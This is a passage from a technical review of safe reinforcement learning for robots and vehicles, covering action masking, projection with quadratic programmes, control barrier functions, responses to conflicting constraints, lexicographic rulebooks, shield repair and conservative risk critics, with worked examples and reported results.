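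$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{\text{perm}} \pi(b \mid s)\,db} \quad \text{for permitted } a$$

There is usually no formula for drawing actions from this distribution, so the program uses a random walk. It repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and draws a new point from the permitted part of that line. With N action dimensions, it takes N³ steps per action. The gradient should account for the integral, just as it accounts for the rescaling when the actions form a list, but Stolz and colleagues treat the integral as a constant because its gradient is too hard to compute. They suspect that this slows learning.

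### How the three masks performed

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with each mask on four simulated tasks. In Seeker, a point moves to a goal around an obstacle. In two separate quadrotor tasks, one in a vertical plane and one in three dimensions, the quadrotor has to hover in place. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot has to walk while keeping the combined size of its six motor commands below a power limit. The table shows the average score per run after training with ten random seeds. Higher scores are better, but they are not comparable between tasks.

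| Task | Permitted share of actions | No mask | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | – |

All the masks beat unmasked PPO, but on the quadrotors they barely beat random replacement. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks have an advantage when the permitted share of actions is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this explanation, because the masks had a very large advantage there even though its permitted share was the smallest.

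The unmasked result on Walker2D is not very informative, because a run ended at the first command above the power limit, and 92% of all possible commands exceed it. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO scored 2,178, with 0.05% of its actions within the former limit. The ray mask scored 11% lower than that, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

Masks made training slower. Training on Seeker took under 3 minutes without a mask, 42 minutes with the generator mask and 97 minutes with the distributional mask. Most of the extra time goes into computing the permitted set, which requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. On Walker2D, the permitted set never changes, but the distributional mask's random walk in six dimensions would have made training about 170 times slower than without the mask, so the researchers didn't use that mask there.

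### Action mapping for separate safe regions

The set of permitted actions isn't always convex. For example, a robot arm that can pass a post on the left or the right has two separate regions of safe movements. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases by training two networks. The first, called the feasibility policy, maps the state and a vector z to an action. It is trained with random values of z, against a model that classifies actions as permitted or forbidden, with the goal of producing all permitted actions equally often and no others. The second network then learns the task by choosing z.

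Nearby values of z can lead to actions in different regions. Early in training, the second network can therefore explore both sides of an obstacle, even though it draws z from a single-peaked distribution.

Theile and colleagues tested action mapping on a simulated seven-joint arm among up to 20 obstacles, with three training runs per method. The arm learned much faster with action mapping or projection than with PPO alone or a Lagrangian version of PPO. Action mapping scored slightly higher than projection and had fewer violations, but some remained because the first network is only approximately correct. When they added a check that stopped the arm whenever an action was still forbidden, action mapping had no violations and got the best score.

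In a second task, an aircraft-like vehicle that can't stop had to collect targets among 30 obstacles. The model that classified its paths was approximate because it covered only about the next two decisions. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection, while the Lagrangian method reduced violations only slightly and hardly learned the task.

### Projection as a quadratic programme

Projection needs no second network, but it has to solve an optimisation problem whenever a proposed action breaks a constraint. If each constraint is a linear inequality in the action, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly:

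$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(s)^\top a \le b_i(s) \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here â is the proposed action, and g_i and b_i describe constraint i in the current state. In the car example, the policy proposes 2 m/s², the gap ahead requires a ≤ −1, and the traffic behind requires a ≥ −3. The nearest acceleration that meets both constraints is −1 m/s².

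All the constraints have to be in the same optimisation programme, because correcting for one can break another. Suppose a policy proposes speeds of 2 for an arm's shoulder and 0 for its elbow. One constraint limits the shoulder to 1, and another requires the two speeds to add up to at least 3, so that the hand moves away from a person. Correcting for the first constraint gives (1, 0). Correcting that result for the second gives (2, 1), which breaks the first again. Solving for both together gives (1, 2).

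*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) is an early system of this kind for robots. It controls an industrial arm with six joints, and the action is each joint's change of angle during the next step. Velocity limits bound this change, and position limits keep it from exceeding the angle left before the joint reaches its limit. The equations of motion turn torque limits into linear inequalities too. In total, there are 36 inequalities for the joints and another 20 for collisions.

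The collision constraints limit how fast the distance d to an obstacle may shrink once it falls below an outer threshold d_M:

$$\dot d \;\ge\; -\xi\,\frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m}$$

With an inner threshold d_m of 5 centimetres, an outer threshold of 20 centimetres and ξ = 0.3 metres per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. At 5 centimetres it may not approach at all, and if it is any closer, it must retreat.

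### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function provides such inequalities more generally. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The action must satisfy

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(s)$$

so h may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. OptLayer's collision constraint has this form, with h = d − d_m.

The limit of −1 m/s² for the car can come from a barrier function. Suppose the car should keep 5 metres plus two seconds of travel from the car ahead, so h = d − 5 − 2v. It drives at 20 metres per second, the car ahead drives at 17, and the gap is 47 metres, which makes h equal to 2. The gap shrinks by 3 metres per second, and accelerating at a also increases the required gap by 2a per second. With α = 0.5, the condition is

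$$-3 - 2a \ge -0.5 \times 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le -1$$

The condition is linear in a because the acceleration affects the car's speed linearly. Krasowski and colleagues point out that suitable barrier functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

### A correction now can leave no safe action later

An action that satisfies the quadratic programme's constraints may lead to a state where no action does, so projection alone doesn't ensure recursive feasibility. For example, OptLayer's position constraint ignores the stopping distance, as clipping did in the earlier joint example. It can let a joint move too fast to stop before its limit, and then no action can satisfy both the position and torque constraints.

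Barrier functions can have the same problem. If the car ahead were standing still, the inequality above would require an acceleration of −9.5 m/s², but the following car's brakes can reach only −7 m/s². The function h is a valid barrier function only if the car can always meet its condition. With several barrier functions, there must always be a single action that meets all their conditions.

One remedy is to require the next state to lie in a control invariant set, a set of states in which the robot always has an available action that keeps it inside the set. Krasowski and colleagues compute such a set in advance for their experiments, but their method of checking actions against it requires too much computation for systems with many dimensions.

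Model predictive control avoids computing the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe. It plans several actions ahead and requires the plan to end in a small region where a known controller can keep the robot safe. It carries out only the first action, then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one, which still leads to the safe region. Moving obstacles make this harder because the safe region may change over time.

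Krasowski and colleagues also found that after actions were moved to the edge of the permitted set a few times in a row, the set often became very small, and rounding errors could then make the programme unsolvable. They suggest projecting actions to a point slightly inside the edge and keeping a backup controller for when the programme has no solution.

### Learning from corrected actions

Projection can also keep the policy from learning to propose safer actions. In the car example, proposals of 2 and −0.9 both become −1 and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the safer proposal. The policy may keep proposing unsafe actions and rely on the correction.

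Sometimes the correction comes only after training. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) trained a simulated arm to carry an object across a table, then added a block to the table. A quadratic programme corrected the policy's actions for collisions and joint limits.

| Position of the new block | Collisions without correction | Collisions with correction | Success with correction |
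| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the way | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Further away | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The arm sometimes couldn't get around the block when it was in the way. The policy kept steering towards the goal as if the block weren't there, and the correction only substituted the nearest safe movement.

If the correction is active during training, the designer has to decide what to record for learning. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

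| Recorded action | Recorded reward |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed | as received |
| Proposed | as received, minus a penalty if the program changed the action |
| Carried out | as received |
| Both | with the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the one carried out |

Recovery RL uses the first option. Pham and colleagues tested the first, third and fourth in simulation. They scale the constraints to make them comparable, and their penalty is the amount by which the proposal breaks the scaled constraints. In the car example, the penalty would be 3 for a proposal of 2 and 0.1 for a proposal of −0.9, which gives the policy a reason to prefer −0.9.

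Without any correction, the arm needed 5,350 runs to reach an average reward of 700 and kept colliding. With OptLayer, it never collided. It needed 4,950 runs when it learned from the actions it proposed, and 3,250 when it also learned from the actions it carried out. When it learned only from the actions it carried out, it never reached 700. Pham and colleagues think these actions were at first too different from those the policy would have chosen. They also trained a real arm for six hours to reach a target next to a cake, and it never touched the cake.

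A designer can also change the learning algorithm. OptLayer is differentiable, so a gradient can pass through it to the policy. This wouldn't help in the car example, because the corrected action stays at −1 when the proposed action changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Another method, published by Richard Cheng and colleagues in 2019, trains a network to predict the corrections and adds its prediction to the policy's action before the final check, so the action is often already safe by then.

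### Which method learned best

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same set of safe states. They trained five versions of common algorithms with ten random seeds each. The system never left the safe set under any of the three methods, while unprotected policies still left it after training.

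On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward when the policy learned from its proposals without a penalty. It also intervened less often than projection. Adding a fixed penalty for each intervention improved both methods, raising their average reward above that of the unprotected policies. Recording the action carried out helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. Pham and colleagues used TRPO, which makes the same assumption. This may be why learning only from corrected actions failed in their work, even though they used projection.

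Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and adding a penalty when actions are continuous, and masking when they are discrete. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. But their comparison used a simple box-shaped mask, and Stolz and colleagues later found masks for other shapes that did much better than random replacement on two of four tasks.

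The choice of replacement action matters too. Theile and colleagues replaced forbidden actions on their arm with staying still. Most proposed actions were forbidden at the start of training, so the arm hardly moved and the agent learned very little. Projection worked well on the same arm. A random safe action would at least have let the agent explore, but finding one requires searching the set of permitted actions.

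## When the constraints cannot all be met

Sometimes a set of masks rules out every action, a projection programme has no solution, or every action exceeds some risk threshold. The robot still has to do something at the next control step. The changes its designer should make afterwards depend on why no permitted action was left.

### Three causes

The requirements may contradict each other in every situation, so that no policy can meet them all. For example, a factory may want an arm to deliver a part every two seconds but limit its speed so much that each trip takes three. In a small model, the designer can find this out before training, because the linear programme for the CMDP has no solution or the shield computation removes every starting state. With neural networks, the usual sign is a multiplier that keeps growing while its cost stays above the limit, although poor training can look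 the same. If the requirements do conflict, more training won't help, and the designer has to change one of them.

The system may also reach a state where it can no longer meet all the requirements, even though they are compatible. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a German motorway. The car must be in the right-hand lane by the time it reaches a no-overtaking sign ahead. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects no problem until the sign is close, and by then the car may be unable to finish overtaking or drop back in time. To identify this cause, a designer can repeat the check from earlier moments in the recording. If the car still had a permitted course five seconds earlier, the remedy is to make the planner look further ahead or to enforce recursive feasibility.

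Finally, a safe action may exist but look unsafe because of estimation errors. Pham and colleagues point out that even a well-defined constraint may depend on the accuracy of a vision system. If the system estimates that an obstacle is 10 centimetres closer than it is, a collision constraint can forbid harmless movements. To check for such errors, a designer can replay the refused actions in an accurate simulator or see whether a trusted controller handles the same situation safely. The remedy is better sensing, more data or recalibrated risk estimates, since changing the requirements would only hide the error.

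During operation, the program usually can't distinguish these causes, because in each case it finds no permitted action. It needs a response that works without identifying the cause.

### Taking the least risky action

The simplest response is to ignore the thresholds and take the action with the lowest estimated risk:

$$a = \arg\min_{b}\, \rho(s,b)$$

Liu and colleagues, who used a risk gate to control simulated insulin dosing, apply this rule when no dose passes the gate. The controller then always has an output, but that output may be unsafe. The estimates may also be least accurate in these cases, since training data often contain few states in which every action is dangerous.

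When there are several risks, the rule must also specify how to combine them. Suppose braking hard carries a 0.25 risk of hitting the car ahead and a 0.30 risk of being hit from behind, while braking gently carries risks of 0.40 and 0.05. Braking hard has the lower maximum (0.30 compared with 0.40), but braking gently has the lower sum (0.45 compared with 0.55).

### Moving to a safe state

Another response is to bring the system to a state where it can remain without breaking any safety requirement. For a robot arm on a fixed base, this is often standstill, as in Kiemel and Kröger's braking method. This works only if the system can still reach such a state, and standstill may not be one. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, may be hit from behind.

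*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples where doing nothing is unsafe. One is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must be off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion, but the mine floods if it stays off too long. The other is the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine uses up oxygen whenever it is under water. Its safe state is the surface, and it must start ascending while it has enough oxygen left to get there.

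A designer has to choose the safe state for each situation and check that the system can reach it safely. For a car, the hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than the traffic lane, but the car must cross other lanes to reach it.

### Relaxing constraints with slack

The projection programme can also permit violations and charge for them. Each constraint gets a slack variable ξ_i, the amount by which the action may exceed its limit, and a weight w_i:

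$$\min_{a,\;\xi \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \sum_i w_i\,\xi_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top a \le b_i + \xi_i$$

This programme always has a solution, but OptLayer has only hard constraints, and its solver returns its current result after ten iterations. If no action meets all the constraints, that result has no clear meaning.

Suppose a car must brake at a ≤ −4 m/s² to keep its gap to the car ahead, but the traffic behind requires a ≥ −3 m/s². The weights are 100 for the gap and 1 for the rear traffic. Ignoring closeness to the proposed action, the programme minimises

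$$100\,(a+4)^2 + (-3-a)^2$$

for a between −4 and −3. Setting the derivative to zero gives 101a = −403, so a is about −3.99. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap violation | Rear violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights 100 and 1 | −3.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Equal weights | −3.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict order, gap first | −4.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict order, rear traffic first | −3.00 | 1 | 0 |

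Only the ratio of the weights matters here, but their size also matters once distance from the proposed action is penalized too. If the policy proposes 0 m/s², weights of 100 and 1 give −3.97 m/s². Setting both weights to 1 gives −2.67 m/s², which breaks the gap constraint by 1.33 m/s² even though the car could brake harder without breaking the rear constraint.

Squared penalties also allow small violations even when the constraints are compatible. If the only constraint is a ≤ −1 and the policy proposes 2, a weight of 100 gives −0.985, although −1 would satisfy the constraint. A designer can avoid this by adding slack only after the hard programme has failed, or by penalising the violation itself instead of its square. With an unsquared penalty, any weight of at least 3 gives exactly −1 in this example. In the conflict between the gap and the rear traffic, unsquared penalties with weights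 of 100 and 1 give exactly −4 (again ignoring the proposal), the same result as a strict order.

### Learning with a strict order

Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, the program minimises the most important cost first, uses the next most important to choose among the actions that tie, and so on. The task reward usually comes last.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one critic per objective and filter the actions in order of importance. They state the method for rewards. For costs, with A₀ as the set of all actions, the rule is

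$$A_i = \Big\{ a \in A_{i-1} \;:\; Q_i(s,a) \le \min_{b \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(s,b) + \tau \Big\}$$

The tolerance τ determines how close two values must be to count as a tie. Here is an invented example:

| Action | Collision risk | Lane-departure risk | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake in lane | 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | 0.09 | 1 | 5 |
| Keep going | 0.60 | 0 | 9 |

With a tolerance near zero, only swerving passes the first filter, so the car leaves its lane to reduce the collision risk by one percentage point. With a tolerance of 0.02, braking also passes, and the car brakes because that does better on the second criterion.

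Unlike a CMDP, this approach needs no cost limits, so it can't become infeasible. The designer can ask for the safest possible policy without knowing how safe that is. But that policy may give up a lot of reward for a little safety. In the earlier example of a car that could drive fast, drive at medium speed or stop, the best CMDP policy earned 6.8 points within both limits. A strict order with a small tolerance would make the car stop every time and earn nothing.

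Skalse and colleagues also describe a version for policy gradients. It maximises each objective while using Lagrange multipliers to keep the more important ones within τ of the values already reached. The algorithm adjusts the policy more slowly for less important objectives, so it can learn all the objectives in a single training run.

The version with action filters provably finds the best policy for a strict order of objectives if there are finitely many states and actions and the tolerance τ is smaller than any difference between two actions' values. Nobody knows that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, the guarantee covers only the two most important objectives, and each may fall short of its best value by up to τ/(1 − γ), because up to τ can be lost at every step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1. If the top objective is a collision probability, the guarantee is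 then useless, because a probability can never be off by more than 1.

In the tests, the first objective was to minimise a safety cost and the second was to maximise reward. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods they were compared with and earned the most reward. The version with action filters was the safest but earned no reward.

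The third test was a car crossing a junction in dense traffic. All the algorithms, including the constrained ones, collided about as often as a car that acted at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the policy improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. This would be a poor outcome for a real car, and a designer should require a minimum level of safety before using such a policy. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

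A thresholded order sets a level at which an objective is good enough and stops taking priority. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier learning methods for lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to these tasks. Some methods could also fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose practical fixes and a new policy-optimisation method, which they say has the potential to solve these problems.

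### Rulebooks for driving

Traffic law contains far more requirements than these tests do. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy organised them. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time spent above the limit, and for a collision with a person, the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A rulebook ranks the rules. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car can always look for the least bad one.

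The ranking may be partial, which means that some pairs of rules have no order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In one example, an obstacle blocks part of the road and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
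| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in the middle, with no order between them. Paths b, c and d are therefore better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't rank b against c, so a manufacturer may choose either. If a regulator later puts clearance above lane keeping, c becomes the best path, and under the opposite order b does. Adding an order between two rules never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already implied.

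A rulebook can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum while keeping a strict order between ranks. NuTonomy's code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

A single order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, also arranges rules in groups but lets priorities differ between scenarios. At a busy junction, for example, hesitation can confuse other drivers, so precautionary rules and rules that promote smooth traffic matter more.

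Huang and colleagues combine a rulebook with reinforcement learning. Their three rules, in order of importance, are to keep a safe distance, to stay in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign, and not to drive faster than traffic further to the left. If the car is still beside a truck when it reaches the sign, then under this order it should break the rule about the sign rather than cut in too closely.

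Huang and colleagues mainly aim to avoid such conflicts. A critic learns to predict future rule violations from a reward that measures how clearly the car satisfies or breaks each rule. A conventional planner generates possible trajectories and uses the critic's output to choose among them. The critic receives the distance to a sign from 100 metres away, so the planner can move the car to the right well before the sign. They report that, in tests on recorded German motorway traffic, the method predicted and prevented violations beyond the planning horizon. They left out speed limits because an ordinary planner can already enforce them.

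### Repairing a shield's specification

A rulebook settles conflicts as they occur, whereas Georgescu and colleagues change the requirements when the model behind a shield turns out to be wrong. Their specification consists of assumptions about how the environment behaves and guarantees that the system must meet as long as the assumptions hold. For the mine, the guarantees require the pump to run after high water and to be off after methane. These requirements are compatible only because the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

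The repair has four steps:

1. A program monitors the environment and detects that an assumption has failed, for example because high water and methane have occurred together.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to allow what happened.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees, and the check repeats until they can all be kept.

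In the mine, the new guarantee allows the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The table shows the results when the assumption failed after training. Success means keeping the repaired guarantees. DQN is a standard algorithm that learns action values.

| Method | Reward | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
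| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, original shield, unshielded when no action is permitted | −747 | 0% |
| DQN, shield with repair | −765 | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | −691 | 1% |

The learned policy earned only slightly less reward with the repaired shield than with the original, and it did much better than a fixed controller with the same repaired guarantees.

In Seaquest, the shield initially assumes that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen. The submarine starts with at most 64 units of oxygen and moves four units of depth per step, so a trip to the maximum depth of 92 and back takes 46 steps. After training, the researchers made oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to 48 units. The same trip now needs 76 units of oxygen, 16 for the first 16 steps and 60 for the other 30, which is more than the submarine can have. In one recorded repair, the program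 dropped two diver-rescue goals and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out.

In the changed game, the submarine always ran out of oxygen with the original shield but never did with repair. Its average reward with repair was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. Two constrained learning methods also kept the submarine safe without repair, but their rewards were only 20 and 22.

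Georgescu and colleagues prove that the system can keep the repaired guarantees from its current state. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the repair may weaken the guarantees as much as necessary, even until they require nothing. Repeated repairs can also be slow, and the agent pauses while each one runs, which is acceptable in a game but not in a car at speed.

### An order of importance is a value judgement

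Georgescu and colleagues could have repaired the mine's specification in the opposite way, by letting the pump run despite the methane. They weakened the flooding rule instead because they judged an explosion to be the greater danger. Few people would disagree, but in most conflicts it is less clear which rule to weaken.

A strict order can also permit a large harm under a lower rule to avoid a trivial breach of a higher one. In a planning test by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second could not avoid hitting one of two vehicles that appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved the car into the opposite lane because this gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there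 at a higher speed. The second order protects the manufacturer from liability but puts the people in the vehicles at greater risk.

One reply is to grade violations by severity, as rulebooks do. This helps the car choose the slower of two impacts under the same rule, but the smallest difference on a higher rule still outweighs any difference on a lower one. A designer can avoid this by splitting a rule, so that serious injuries rank above lane keeping and scratched paint ranks below it. Tolerances also help by treating small differences as ties, which can keep the car from swerving just to reduce its collision risk by one percentage point. But someone still has to choose the tolerance, and small concessions can add up over many steps.

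Slack weights can balance a large violation against a small one, but they are value judgements too. If the squared violations of the gap and rear constraints have weights of 100 and 1, exceeding the gap constraint by 1 m/s² counts as being as bad as exceeding the rear constraint by 10 m/s². An order of importance is at least easier for outsiders to read and dispute than a set of weights. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate, rather than from engineers.

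## Cautious and less cautious safe behaviour

A designer has to decide how cautious a robot should be even when its constraints don't conflict. A lower risk threshold or a larger safety distance usually prevents some violations, but the robot gets less of its task done and the safety mechanism replaces more of its actions. A policy that is still learning also has fewer actions to try.

Lost exploration is easy to overlook because a run that never starts can't contain a violation. *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports blocked runs separately. Its program predicts each run with a learned model and doesn't start the run if the predicted risk is above a limit. In one simulated task with a risk limit of 0.05, a car had to cross a junction without hitting another car. It had no collisions in training sessions of up to eight runs, but the program blocked an average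 of 1.4 runs per session. With a risk limit of 0.2, a swimming robot exceeded its joint limits 0.4 times per session, and the program blocked 1.1 runs.

### Comparing mechanisms along a curve

Most safety mechanisms have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, so a test at one setting gives only one point on a curve. Suppose a robot with mechanism A reaches 60 targets per minute and has 8 collisions per 1,000 hours, while with mechanism B it reaches 50 targets and has 4 collisions. A is faster and B is safer, but this doesn't show which is the better mechanism. These invented results for several settings do:

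| Collisions per 1,000 hours | Targets per minute with A | Targets per minute with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | 54 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 44 |

A designer should choose A if four collisions are acceptable, and B if only one is. Kiemel and colleagues compared their risk networks this way, at equal shares of replaced actions. A curve also shows where more caution stops helping. In their ball scene, for example, raising the initial intervention rate from 15% to 30% made the arm no safer per target.

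Better training can improve both safety and task success. In *SAGE* (2026), robots carry a payload together. Adding a filter based on control barrier functions reduced the number of steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. With the same filter and a new training method, the success rate was 71.0%, and 0.5 steps per thousand had collisions.

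### Critics that overestimate risk on purpose

A cost critic that underestimates a risk can cause an accident, while one that overestimates it only wastes an opportunity. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore bias their critic upwards. They train it to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

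where D is the recorded data and y is the usual target from the Bellman equation. The first part lowers the predicted risk of the recorded actions and raises that of the actions the current policy would choose. With finitely many actions, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{D(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here D(a | s) is the share of recorded steps in state s that used action a. Suppose a car's policy swerves 40% of the time and brakes the other 60%, but the car swerved in only 10% of the recorded steps. With α = 0.02, the predicted risk of swerving rises by 0.06 and that of braking falls by 0.007. The critic overestimates the policy's risk by 0.02 on average, and most of the extra caution applies to the unfamiliar action. However, the prediction for a familiar action can be slightly too low.

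The robot draws actions from its policy until the predicted risk of one is below a threshold. If 100 attempts fail, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. The critic also supplies the cost for a Lagrangian method that trains the policy, and each update may change the policy only a little. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is then at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

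In this bound, χ is the limit the designer chose, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits the change in the policy, and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.01, the fraction that contains ε_C is 0.14. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives 14, far above any possible probability. The critic would have to overestimate by 0.14 on average to cancel this term.

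Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task reward. Lowering χ, the failure limit, reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the robots failed quite often at first, because the critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 runs.

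### Preparing for everything that could happen

Some mechanisms are cautious because they assume that people may do anything physically possible. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that every joint of a person's body can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If the robot's arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the person's hand could by then be anywhere within 60 centimetres of where it is now. The program has to keep the robot's arm out of this whole region, although the hand will occupy only a small part of it.

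Tail measures such as conditional value at risk also add caution, because they give rare bad outcomes extra weight. The entropic measure of Lederer and colleagues has a parameter β that controls this weight. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of leading to a state with a predicted safety cost of 1, and otherwise leads to a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.001. The entropic measure is 0.0017 with β = 1 and 0.31 with β = 10, so a threshold of 0.1 permits the action when β = 1 but forbids it when β = 10.

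Designers have more reason to choose such settings for long runs. If each step keeps the robot inside its safe region with probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed probability over K steps is only (1 − δ)ᴷ. At ten decisions per second, a 99% guarantee for one minute requires a δ of about 0.000017. In Lederer and colleagues' bound, δ = exp(−β(ξ̄ − ξ)), so β times the safety margin ξ̄ − ξ must be about 11, compared with 4.6 for a 99% guarantee over a single step.

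### Sharing out a risk budget

With several constraints, a designer can also add caution by accident. Suppose the total risk of a collision must be at most 0.06, and the designer splits this equally into thresholds of 0.02 for the arm hitting the person, the table and itself. An action with risks of 0.03, 0.005 and 0.005 fails because the first risk exceeds its threshold, although the total is only 0.04.

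Allocation by need sets the thresholds for each action separately. Here, thresholds of 0.045, 0.0075 and 0.0075 would permit the action. They still add up to 0.06, so by the union bound the chance of any collision is at most 0.06. Suitable thresholds exist exactly when the three risks add up to no more than 0.06, so the program can just check the sum.

The difference grows quickly with the number of constraints. If every combination of risks were equally common, the sum test would permit 4.5 times as many actions as an equal split among three risks, and 65 times as many among six. Real risks aren't spread so evenly, but a robot is often near one limit and far from the others, and an equal split then leaves most of the budget unused.

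Allocation by need is sound only if the estimates aren't too low and all assume the agent follows the same policy afterwards. The total must also cover the right period. If 0.06 is the limit for a whole run, an action that uses 0.04 leaves 0.02 for the rest of the run. Adding the risks also gives all collisions equal weight. The designer can correct this with a separate cap on the worst harm, for example 0.02 for hitting the person. The action above would then pass only if its 0.03 risk was of hitting the table rather than the person.

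A Lagrangian method needs its limits set before a training step, so it can't choose them for each action. It can still move unused allowance from one constraint to another that would use it, as long as the total stays the same. The multipliers show where the extra allowance would increase the reward most.

### Relaxing without giving up safety

If predictions have to cover less time, a robot can be less cautious and keep its safety guarantee. Thumm and Althoff's policy chooses an action every 200 milliseconds, but their safety program checks the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds. If it checked only when the policy chose an action, it would have to allow for another 200 milliseconds of the person's movement, or 40 centimetres at full speed. Assuming that people will move as they usually do would further shrink the region the person might reach, but the guarantee would fail whenever someone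 moved unusually.

Another option is to adjust the risk threshold to the failures observed so far. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set it before each round of training to

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\big(\chi - \hat V\big)$$

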